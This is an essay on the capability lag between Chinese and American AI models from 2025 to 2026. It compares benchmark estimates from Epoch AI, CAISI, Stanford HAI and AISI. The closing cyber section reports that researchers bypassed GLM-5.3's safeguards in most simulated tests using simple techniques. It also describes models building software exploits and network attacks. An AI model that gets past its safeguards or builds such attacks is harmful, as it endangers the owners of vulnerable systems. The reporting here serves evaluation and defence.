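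The factor of two is the weak part of this calculation. Epoch AI scores V3 above both the June and the October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the March 2025 update may have raised V3's score. Without the factor of two, V3 was probably a little cheaper than the trend. Either way, DeepSeek had cut the cost of a training run in the tens of millions of dollars by several times. That is impressive engineering, but a much smaller saving than people imagined when they compared $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on data centers.

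### The last week of January

After DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store, Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday, January 27. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Investors feared that if a strong model needed so few chips, AI companies would buy fewer of them.

Investors were reacting to a cost figure that had been public for a month. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling". He wrote that whenever training becomes cheaper, companies spend the savings on training better models, because those are worth so much to them. His prediction was right for 2025, as AI companies kept buying more chips. In July, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

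President Trump told Republican members of Congress the same day that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, and he welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. The warning was too general to be proved wrong. If it meant that China had a serious competitor, it has held up well, since Chinese developers stayed within a year of the frontier throughout 2025.

The investor Marc Andreessen had written a day earlier that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". Many people repeated the phrase, which wrongly implied that China had reached this point before the United States.

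### Sputnik or 1949

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. The United States launched its first satellite on January 31, 1958, just under four months later. DeepSeek's R1 came out a little over four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, so the two lags were nearly the same length, but the United States was behind in the first case and ahead in the second.

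The Soviet atomic test of 1949 is a closer match. In both cases, a rival reproduced something the United States had already done, sooner than most American officials expected, and the United States remained ahead. Kurchatov's team knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and DeepSeek knew from o1-preview that a model could learn to reason at length. Evidence was also available before each shock. The CIA knew about the calcium shipments, and the V3 report had been public since late December 2024.

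The Soviet government tried to keep its test secret, while DeepSeek published R1's method and let anyone download the model. As a result, R1 had a large influence on other researchers. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on it in some way. The Soviet bomb also ended an American monopoly, but OpenAI had no monopoly on reasoning models in January 2025, because Google already had an experimental one.

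Andreessen's comparison works better for cost. Amodei thought V3's low cost was in line with the existing trend, but added that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate such a reduction. An American company might therefore reasonably have felt that it was behind on price.

Whether a government compares DeepSeek's releases to Sputnik or to the Soviet atomic test of 1949 affects what it does next. After Sputnik, the United States set out to overtake the Soviet Union, and Congress created NASA and paid for more science teaching. A government that sees a repeat of 1949 concludes instead that its lead is shorter than it had planned for. It may still speed up, as Truman did when he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, but it can no longer assume that it will be the only one with the technology.

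### Seven to ten months

Of these reactions, only Amodei's essay gave an estimate of the lag. He thought it fair to say that DeepSeek had made a model close to the performance of American models "7-10 months older". Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before it, in November and December, which makes the gap 7 to 10 months.

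This lag is measured between training dates; V3 was released only six months after Sonnet. Amodei believed that Sonnet was still clearly better at practical programming, so he may have thought the true lag was longer. Part of his evidence came from Anthropic's private tests, which nobody else could check. He also had an interest in the answer, because he ran a competing company and was asking for stricter export controls.

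The estimate covered V3, not R1. Amodei thought R1 had essentially replicated o1, with similar results, so the lag in reasoning models would be much shorter. He attributed this to reinforcement learning for reasoning being so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and any company with a strong base model could afford that. He called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected it to pass once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

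DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 fits the first part of this explanation well. Events in 2025 fit the second part less well. The lag did grow, but Alibaba and Moonshot AI also produced strong reasoning models, so more companies could build them. Amodei may also have underrated R1's originality. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objects that he passed over R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered significantly more important than R1.

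Seven to ten months has held up better as an estimate of the general lag than anything else written that week. CAISI's May 2026 estimate of eight months falls within that range.

Many people took R1 as proof that the export controls had failed. Amodei disagreed, noting that DeepSeek's reported chips were largely ones the rules had allowed at some point, such as the H800 and the weaker H20, which was still legal when he wrote. Any H100s would have had to be smuggled, though Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied with the rules. Amodei did not think the controls could have kept a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, but he expected the controls to matter when companies needed millions. He also claimed that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than its American rivals. That is hard to reconcile with Liang Wenfeng's complaint six months earlier that chip bans were DeepSeek's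 main problem, although Liang may have been thinking about his next model.

### The rest of the year

The table gives Epoch AI's scores for DeepSeek's releases and for two important models from other Chinese companies, alongside the best American score at the time.

| Date | Chinese model | Score | Best American model by then | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 26, 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 136.5 | o1 | 142.3 |
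| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.3 | o1 | 142.3 |
| May 28 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 141.8 | o3 | 146.8 |
| July 25 | Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking | 145.3 | o3-pro | 148.8 |
| August 21 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 138.5 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| September 29 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 144.7 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| November 6 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
| December 1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 |

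R1 came closer to the best American score than any later model in the table. From July, DeepSeek was no longer the leading Chinese developer. By December, no Chinese release had clearly beaten Alibaba's July model, while the best American score had risen by more than five points.

V3.1 scored lower than R1-0528, but their margins of error overlap. Another tester, CAISI, evaluated R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 in September, along with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4, and judged V3.1 the best of the three DeepSeek models. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, V3.1 solved 54.8% of tasks and R1-0528 solved 44.6%. R1-0528 did slightly better on graduate-level science. Their ranking depends on how much weight a tester gives to practical programming.

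In September, CAISI reported that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, but it did not estimate the lag in months. The American lead was largest in software engineering and cyber skills, where the best model solved over 20% more tasks. The 20% seems to be a relative figure in software engineering, since Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the SWE-Bench tasks, 12 percentage points more than V3.1. GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while V3.1 solved 40.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the two models were less than a percentage point apart.

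The evaluation also undercut DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 on 13 benchmarks and cost an average of 35% less to use. In January, few people had distinguished the cost of training a model from the price of using it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced these results with the words "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Eight months earlier, President Trump had described DeepSeek as a wake-up call. DeepSeek's position had worsened since then, but "far behind" was an exaggeration, because the best Chinese models on September 30 were about as good as American ones from that spring.

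In November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. CAISI again did not give the lag in months, but its scores allow a rough estimate. Kimi solved 56.2% of the SWE-Bench tasks and 40.0% of the Cybench tasks, while Opus 4 solved 66.7% and 46.9%. Opus 4 came out five and a half months before Kimi, so the lag in both skills was probably longer than that. The lag in mathematics was shorter. Kimi scored 93.1% on one competition, slightly more than the three-month-old GPT-5, and 84.3% on another, where GPT-5 scored 91.9%.

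CAISI chose the benchmarks, and it is part of a government that wanted to show American models ahead. Even so, its results agree fairly well with those of Epoch AI, which is independent and uses a different mix of tests.

### Counting back to o3

Epoch AI calculated a lag for every day on which it had scores for both countries. The lag is the time since the best American score had last been no higher than the best Chinese score on that day, with scores within one point treated as equal. Epoch counted only models that had their country's highest score when they came out. It dropped the earliest such model from each country because its data begin in January 2023 and those two were probably not the best of their time.

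On December 1, 2025, the best Chinese score was 145.28, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max from September. With the one-point tolerance, an American model had to score more than 146.28 to count as better. The leading American model in early April was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 144.03. OpenAI's o3, released on April 16, scored 146.76. That was 229 days, or 7.5 months, before December 1.

The gap in points also implies a lag of 7.5 months. Gemini 3 Pro was 8.7 points ahead of Qwen3-Max on December 1, and the best models have recently gained 14 points a year. The exact match is luck, but two calculations from the same scores could easily have differed by months.

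The 7.5-month figure depends on some of the choices of method. Removing the tolerance doesn't change it, because no earlier American model scored between 145.28 and 146.28. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, o3 would be treated as equal to Qwen3-Max, and the count would start with o3-pro on June 10, which gives 5.7 months. Counting from the day OpenAI published o3's results, in December 2024, gives 11.4 months. Qwen3-Max's score is very uncertain (140 to 153), although Alibaba's July model has almost the same score and a narrower range.

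The low end of Epoch AI's range for the whole period, four to 14 months, is hard to reproduce from its table. A literal reading of the procedure gives a lag of only one and a half months on the day R1 came out, because the full o1 had passed R1's level on December 5. Epoch AI may instead be counting from the release of the last American model that was no better than the Chinese one. For R1 that was o1-mini, a smaller model released on the same day as o1-preview, which makes the lag 4.3 months. The same reading gives 8.2 months for December 1, counted from Gemini 2.5 Pro's release on March 25. Neither reading reproduces the full range from the scores in the table, so the average is better treated as "about seven months" than as an exact figure.

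The average also doesn't show how the lag changed within the year. By the literal procedure, the lag grew from a little over three months in July, when Alibaba's model came out, to more than twice that by December. Epoch AI's analysis stops at the end of 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed o3.

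## January to May 2026: eight months or under 3 percent

In the spring of 2026, the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one and called the gap "effectively closed". On April 24, DeepSeek released V4 and conceded that it trailed by three to six months. A week later, CAISI tested V4 and put the lag at eight months. Epoch AI, using data up to May 28, found that open-weight models had been four months behind since January. Most of these figures are compatible once they are converted to the same units.

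### DeepSeek's new model

The larger version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as it used for V3. Epoch AI estimates that training V4 Pro took about three times as much computation as V3 and about a seventh as much as OpenAI's GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

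V4's main technical advance was in handling long texts. Normally a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes a great deal of computation when there are a million of them. V4 compresses its record of earlier tokens and, in some layers, uses only the most relevant parts. At a million tokens, V4 Pro uses 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model and 10% as much memory for this record.

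DeepSeek also changed the later stages of training. It trained separate specialist models in mathematics, programming and other subjects, using the trial-and-error method it had used for R1. It then trained a single model to imitate them. The single model generated its own answers, and the training pushed its choice of each token toward what the specialists would have chosen.

V4 caused much less alarm than R1 had. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire judged that V4 was probably the strongest Chinese model, but only narrowly ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1. DeepSeek had adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips, but admitted it lacked enough chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. US officials asserted that DeepSeek had trained the model on smuggled Nvidia chips. McGuire notes that DeepSeek reported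 which chips it used to train V3, but not V4.

### Three to six months, in reasoning

DeepSeek's "3 to 6 months" figure comes from a paragraph in its technical report about reasoning benchmarks, which are mostly mathematics and programming contests. People often quote it as if it applied to the whole model. In the same paragraph, DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

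GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19, 2026. If V4's reasoning ability lies between theirs, the backward-looking lag on V4's release day was between two and four and a half months. DeepSeek therefore gave a range for the lag that was slightly higher than its own scores implied.

DeepSeek's results were weaker for agent work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a long task. In an internal evaluation, V4 Pro outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and approached Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The same calculation gives a lag of five to seven months. DeepSeek had reason to present its model favorably, so this is strong evidence that the lag in agent work was at least five months.

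Four days before V4 came out, Lambert (2026) warned in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number for the gap hides which capabilities the models have. V4 is an example, because on DeepSeek's own evidence its lag was about twice as long in agent work as in reasoning. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quotes the figure of three to six months and adds that the gap "feels further". People who use a model for long practical tasks would probably agree.

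### CAISI's nine benchmarks

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. It chose the benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop one after seeing V4 do well on it. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, with two earlier American models for comparison. GPT-5.5 came out one day before V4.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
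| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | not available | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
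| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 nearly tied with GPT-5.5 in mathematics and was six percentage points behind on GPQA-Diamond. It solved more of the mathematics problems than Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old.

Three benchmarks account for most of the American lead, and V4 was 33 to 39 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on each. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking exercises, and CAISI estimated V4's score from a sample of them. In PortBench, a model rewrites a working program in another programming language and is scored on how many hidden checks the new version passes. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles.

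PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are *held-out* benchmarks, whose tasks stay private so that developers cannot train models on them. CAISI calls the ARC-AGI-2 set "semi-private" because a few outsiders may have seen it.

CAISI calculated a combined score with the IRT method, adding older results so that it could compare 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Of the nine tests V4 took, ARC-AGI-2 was the only one for abstract reasoning, so it counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. This lowered V4's score, because mathematics, its strongest subject, would have counted for a third of the total instead of a fifth if CAISI had weighted all nine tests equally. But CAISI's weighting seems more sensible, since high-school mathematics contests are surely not a third of what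 people want from an AI model, and the best models now make almost no mistakes on them.

V4's combined score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months before V4, on August 7, 2025. CAISI's trend lines also show an American lead of roughly eight months.

### From 460 points to odds

Since 400 points on CAISI's scale mean ten times the odds, the two combined scores give

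odds ratio = 10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14.

If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. CAISI's May chart rounds the increase in odds for every 200 points from 3.16 times to three times, which gives an odds ratio of 12.5. The margins of error matter more than this rounding. CAISI gives each score a range of 28 points either way, which allows an odds ratio from about 11 to 18.

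The ratio applies to a single task, not to a whole benchmark. On PortBench, GPT-5.5's odds were 78 to 22 and V4's were 44 to 56, an odds ratio of only 4.5. One reason the ratio is lower there is that both models nearly always pass a benchmark's easiest tasks and fail its hardest, which brings their average scores closer together.

The eight-month figure is a backward-looking lag, so it does not depend directly on how good GPT-5.5 was or whether it came out at all. The 460-point gap measures how far ahead the leader was in April. Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead of V4, which gives it about three times V4's odds.

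### The dispute over private tests

CAISI is part of the US government, and its result suited the government. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarks that the center "likely has its own political agenda". In the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, the user ollin offered two interpretations of the scores. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 for public benchmarks, leaving it weaker on unfamiliar tasks, or, less charitably, the US government may have found that American models do best on tests that only the government can run. The user favored the first interpretation but would not have been surprised if a Chinese government tester had reached the opposite conclusion.

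Outsiders cannot check PortBench, and CAISI had not yet published a full description of it. But secrecy also makes such a test useful. Once tasks are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and developers can adjust their training until the scores rise. A private test is the natural way to find out whether a model's skill extends to new problems.

*How far behind are open models?*, a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. These ranges almost match DeepSeek's and CAISI's figures for V4. The analysis covers open models in general and has only about 110 data points, so the match may be partly coincidence.

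The less charitable interpretation also contains some factual errors. ollin lists CTF-Archive-Diamond as private, but CAISI describes CTF-Archive as a public benchmark in a later report. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, which is not part of the government. Of the three tests on which V4 did worst, the government had sole control of only PortBench.

GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap American model, scored 73% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as V4's 74% and 44%. Those scores are a problem for both interpretations. If V4's drop between the two tests proved that DeepSeek had trained it for public benchmarks, GPT-5.4 mini's similar drop would prove that OpenAI had done the same. If PortBench favored American models, GPT-5.4 mini should have beaten V4 on it. A simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and better separates strong models from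 middling ones. On that view, V4's PortBench score is good evidence that it is less capable than Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5, but weak evidence for any particular explanation of the gap.

A better objection is that CAISI's test setup may have put V4 at a disadvantage. In an agent test, the result depends on the software that connects the model to its tools and on how much text the model may produce before the tester stops it. CAISI used the same software for every model and set a budget for each test. DeepSeek tested V4 with its own software, which allowed up to 500 steps, and reported 80.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, close to Opus 4.6's 80.8%. On the same public benchmark, CAISI measured 74% for V4 and 79% for Opus 4.6, which are drops of about seven points and two points. Chance could explain some of this difference, but CAISI's software may also have suited V4 less well.

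CAISI checked for mistakes of this kind. It ran V4 on servers it rented itself, using the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests the model was working properly. But GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, so this is weak evidence that V4 was also working properly on the agent tests, where it fell furthest behind. Even so, a poor setup is unlikely to explain the whole 34-point gap on PortBench, where V4's margin of error was about five points.

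Another commenter in the thread objected that CAISI seemed to have left out Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. The objection is fair, because the report's headline figure is the lag of China as a whole. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025, five months before Kimi K2.6 came out. Including Kimi might have made the lag look shorter in CAISI's tests too, but McGuire thought the three Chinese models were about equal, which suggests that the change would have been small.

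CAISI also found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model good enough and cheap enough for a fair comparison. In September 2025, CAISI had found an earlier DeepSeek model more expensive than a comparable American one. CAISI would probably not have reported the change if it only wanted to disparage DeepSeek.

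The strongest support for CAISI's estimate comes from tests by Britain's AISI. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that AISI gave V4 Pro 70 short tests of cyber skills. V4 scored between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which implies a lag of five to eight and a half months. Britain is an American ally, but it has no leading AI company of its own to favor. CAISI's estimate of eight months is near the top of this range. DeepSeek's own results for agent work gave five to seven months, so the two estimates differ by only one to three months.

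### What 39 leaderboard points mean

Stanford's 2.7% comes from the Arena leaderboard, formerly called LMArena. Visitors to its website type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to calculate a chess-style rating for each model. In March 2026, Stanford HAI recorded 1,503 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score. The figure does not cover V4, which DeepSeek had not yet released.

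In a chess-style rating, the difference between two models predicts how often one beats the other:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39 / 400)) ≈ 0.56.

Voters should therefore prefer Claude's answer to Dola-Seed's about 56 times in 100. The 39-point gap measures only this small but real advantage.

The percentage adds no information, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%, but the win rate would still be 56%. If it subtracted 1,400, Claude would have 103 points and Dola-Seed 64, a lead of 61%. Percentages on this scale are also small even when the models are very unequal. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model, the small Vicuna-13B, by 174 points. Stanford HAI reports this lead as 15.2%, but it corresponds to a win rate of 73%.

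A rating gap can be converted into time by dividing it by the rate at which the top rating has been rising. The best American model had 1,405 points in February 2025 and 1,503 in March 2026, a gain of about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap equals a little over five months. Counting from GPT-4's 1,322 points in the spring of 2023, the pace was slower and the gap equals about seven months. The gap that Stanford HAI described as effectively closed was therefore five to seven months by its own data. This is only an approximation, since Arena ratings shift as models join the site.

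The gap on the leaderboard has also widened. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was five points, or 0.4%, behind the best American model. The 39-point gap is almost eight times as large. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the gap has fluctuated, and it is right that American models no longer lead by the margins of 2023.

Unlike CAISI's tests, Arena measures which answers voters prefer. Stanford HAI warns that voters can choose an answer for its length or style, and that developers can improve their ratings by adapting models to the site. Many everyday questions are also too easy to separate good models. If both answers are correct, the vote depends on taste and the win rate moves toward 50%. PortBench tasks are long, and a solution either works or doesn't, so a difference in ability is more likely to show in the scores.

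### Epoch AI's four months

Epoch AI estimates that China trails by four months, half of CAISI's estimate, but much of the difference comes from Epoch's lenient rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Under the stricter rule, the estimate was six months.

The average gap in points suggests an even longer lag. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for this gap is 7 to 11 points, or six to nine and a half months at the recent pace of progress. CAISI's estimate of eight months falls in the middle of this range, even though the two groups used different tests and weights.

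The remaining differences are in what each group measured. Epoch AI averaged over almost five months, while CAISI's figure depends heavily on one model. Epoch AI included open-weight models from every country, but the leading ones were Chinese. It listed V4 without a score, so V4 had no direct effect on the result. It also relied mainly on public benchmarks, which it cautions may make its estimate too low. It says open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers work harder at raising public scores.

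On this evidence, six to eight months is a better estimate of China's lag in general ability than four. The four-month figure measures only how old an American model had to be before the data could no longer show that it was better than the Chinese one.

### Whether the gap was growing

CAISI's chart shows the American and Chinese trend lines moving apart. Brand and Lambert (2026) also point to this widening in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. The Decoder objects that another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, shows a fairly constant gap. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

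Part of the disagreement is about the starting date. On Epoch AI's index, R1 was only three points behind the best American model in January 2025, and the gap had grown to almost nine points by December. A trend line that starts around the time of R1 will therefore show a widening gap. In the first months of 2026, the gap hardly changed. On January 1, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 7.7 points. By the end of April, both countries had better models, and GPT-5.5 Pro led Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points. (Epoch AI recalculates its scores as new results arrive, so these differ slightly from its earlier figures for the same models.)

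McGuire thought the gap might be widening because American companies were using AI to develop their next models faster. Epoch AI's scores up to April show no sign of this. But its index includes only models with enough public results, and Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model that month, only to selected organizations.

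## June to December 2026: Kimi K3 and the present estimates

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. Three weeks later, CAISI judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In May, CAISI had put DeepSeek's V4 eight months behind, so China's lag seemed to have shrunk by two months.

Most of that gain probably came from a change in the tests. Abstract puzzles had made up a fifth of V4's combined score in May and were among its weakest areas, but CAISI's July tests did not include any. On seven of the eight tests given to both models, their scores were within about two percentage points of each other. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only on a set of hacking exercises, of which it solved 39% and V4 an estimated 32%. Taken literally, CAISI's two results put GLM-5.2 four months of American progress ahead of V4. The individual scores don't support such a large difference,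 so it makes more sense to treat six and eight months as two measurements of roughly the same gap.

Z.ai had made a stronger claim, placing GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. On CAISI's private programming test, PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 60% even for Opus 4.6, from February. CAISI had tried to get the best results it could from GLM-5.2. In the mathematics tests, for example, it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which the model scored 5 to 10% lower.

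### The week of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. The next day, Axios wrote that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Kimi K3 had beaten the newest American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the Arena leaderboard's tests of web page coding. It had also passed Opus 4.8 in Arena's general ranking, and it cost 40% less.

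Moonshot's own results were just as impressive, with Kimi K3 beating Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose tested either vision or agent work. None tested cyber skills, biology or very long texts, and they included little serious mathematics. Even on this selection, Kimi K3 lost to Fable 5 on about two-thirds of the benchmarks.

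Axios suggested that the eight-month lead CAISI had measured in the spring "may have collapsed". But Axios was comparing voters' opinions of web pages with a different model's combined score on nine tests. On Epoch AI's index, the backward-looking lag had hardly changed. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, was about five months behind when it came out in April, and Kimi K3 was about as far behind in July.

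The gap in points shrank. At the end of April, the best American model on Epoch AI's index led the best Chinese one by 7.8 points. In July, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 4.5 points, according to scaling01's preliminary figures. The best Chinese score had risen by about four points in under three months, while the best score among generally available American models had risen by less than one. The headlines therefore reflected both real Chinese progress and a pause at the American frontier, or at least in the part visible to the public.

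### One model and several lags

scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's lag in several ways. The results are one analyst's work, done within days of the release, but they show how much the answer depends on the choice of scale.

| Scale | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | nearest American releases | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index | trend lines | 2.9 |
| Preliminary ECI | nearest American releases | 4.4 to 5.3 |
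| Preliminary ECI | trend lines | 6.1 |
| Preliminary ECI | forecast of when China reaches Mythos Preview's level | 11 |

The index from the testing company Artificial Analysis gives the shortest lag, about one and a half months by interpolation. Kimi K3 ranked between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the index, and Moonshot had concentrated on both. scaling01 considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability, because it does not account for how hard each benchmark is.

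The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes difficulty into account. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 made two estimates. The first converted the model's Artificial Analysis score into ECI points, using the relationship between the two indexes for earlier models, and gave 158.3. The second fitted the ECI formula directly to the benchmark results available by then and gave 155.5. The gap of almost three points equals more than two months of progress at the recent pace. scaling01 used the lower figure, which turned out to be slightly too low.

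One reason for the lower figure was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Kimi K3 did worse on it than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old, so it was more than seven months behind in advanced mathematics. On the same day, it was ahead of every American rival in designing web pages. An average over many subjects is useful for comparing countries, but few users would experience a lag of exactly five months.

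The 11-month figure depends on more assumptions than the others. Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161, with a range from 158 to 166. Using the trends of individual companies instead of the national trend line, scaling01 expected Moonshot to reach that score on December 23 and Z.ai on December 31, which would make the lag under nine months. These dates are less certain than they look because each company's trend is based on only a few releases.

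### Cyber skills

Governments have tested Chinese models most closely for skill at cyberattacks. AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, but it could not tell from this estimate whether they would soon match the jumps in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, which were among the largest it had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had only reached the level of American models from before April.

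AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* a week after the model's release. One test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model receives a copy of V8 (the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome) with a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It gets partial credit for steps such as crashing the program or reading its memory. The best result is *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. With partial credit, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

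The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best public American models. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success shows a danger to small, badly protected networks but not to well-defended ones.

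UK AISI and CAISI did not use these results to estimate a lag in months. They called the results preliminary because Moonshot had not yet released the weights and the way the model was running limited which tests they could use. Still, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on April 7, had scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier tests. Kimi K3 was therefore more than three months behind in building such attacks, and possibly much more.

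Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3, which was available by August 21. In *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, Z.ai writes that it kept GLM-5.2's base model and made every improvement in *post-training*, in which a developer refines a base model with examples and trial and error. Z.ai also reports that cyber skill grew faster than it had expected, and that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on benchmarks for building attacks. The reported doubling is plausible, and if it applies to ExploitBench, it would put GLM-5.3 above Kimi K3 but probably still below Mythos Preview.

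Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, an ability they had first seen in Mythos Preview. They also bypassed the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index and gives a longer lag, placing GLM-5.3 at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier.

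| Tester | Chinese model | Comparable American model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | at most 4½ |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | none named | 6 to 7 |

The figure of at most four and a half months is the time from the launch of Mythos Preview to August 21. It is a milestone lag for a single ability, while Barry's is a backward-looking lag on a scale of general cyber skill. Both can be right, because a model that can build a complete attack may still succeed much less often than the first model that could. The shorter figure probably matters more to people defending computer networks, because an attacker with a downloaded model can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

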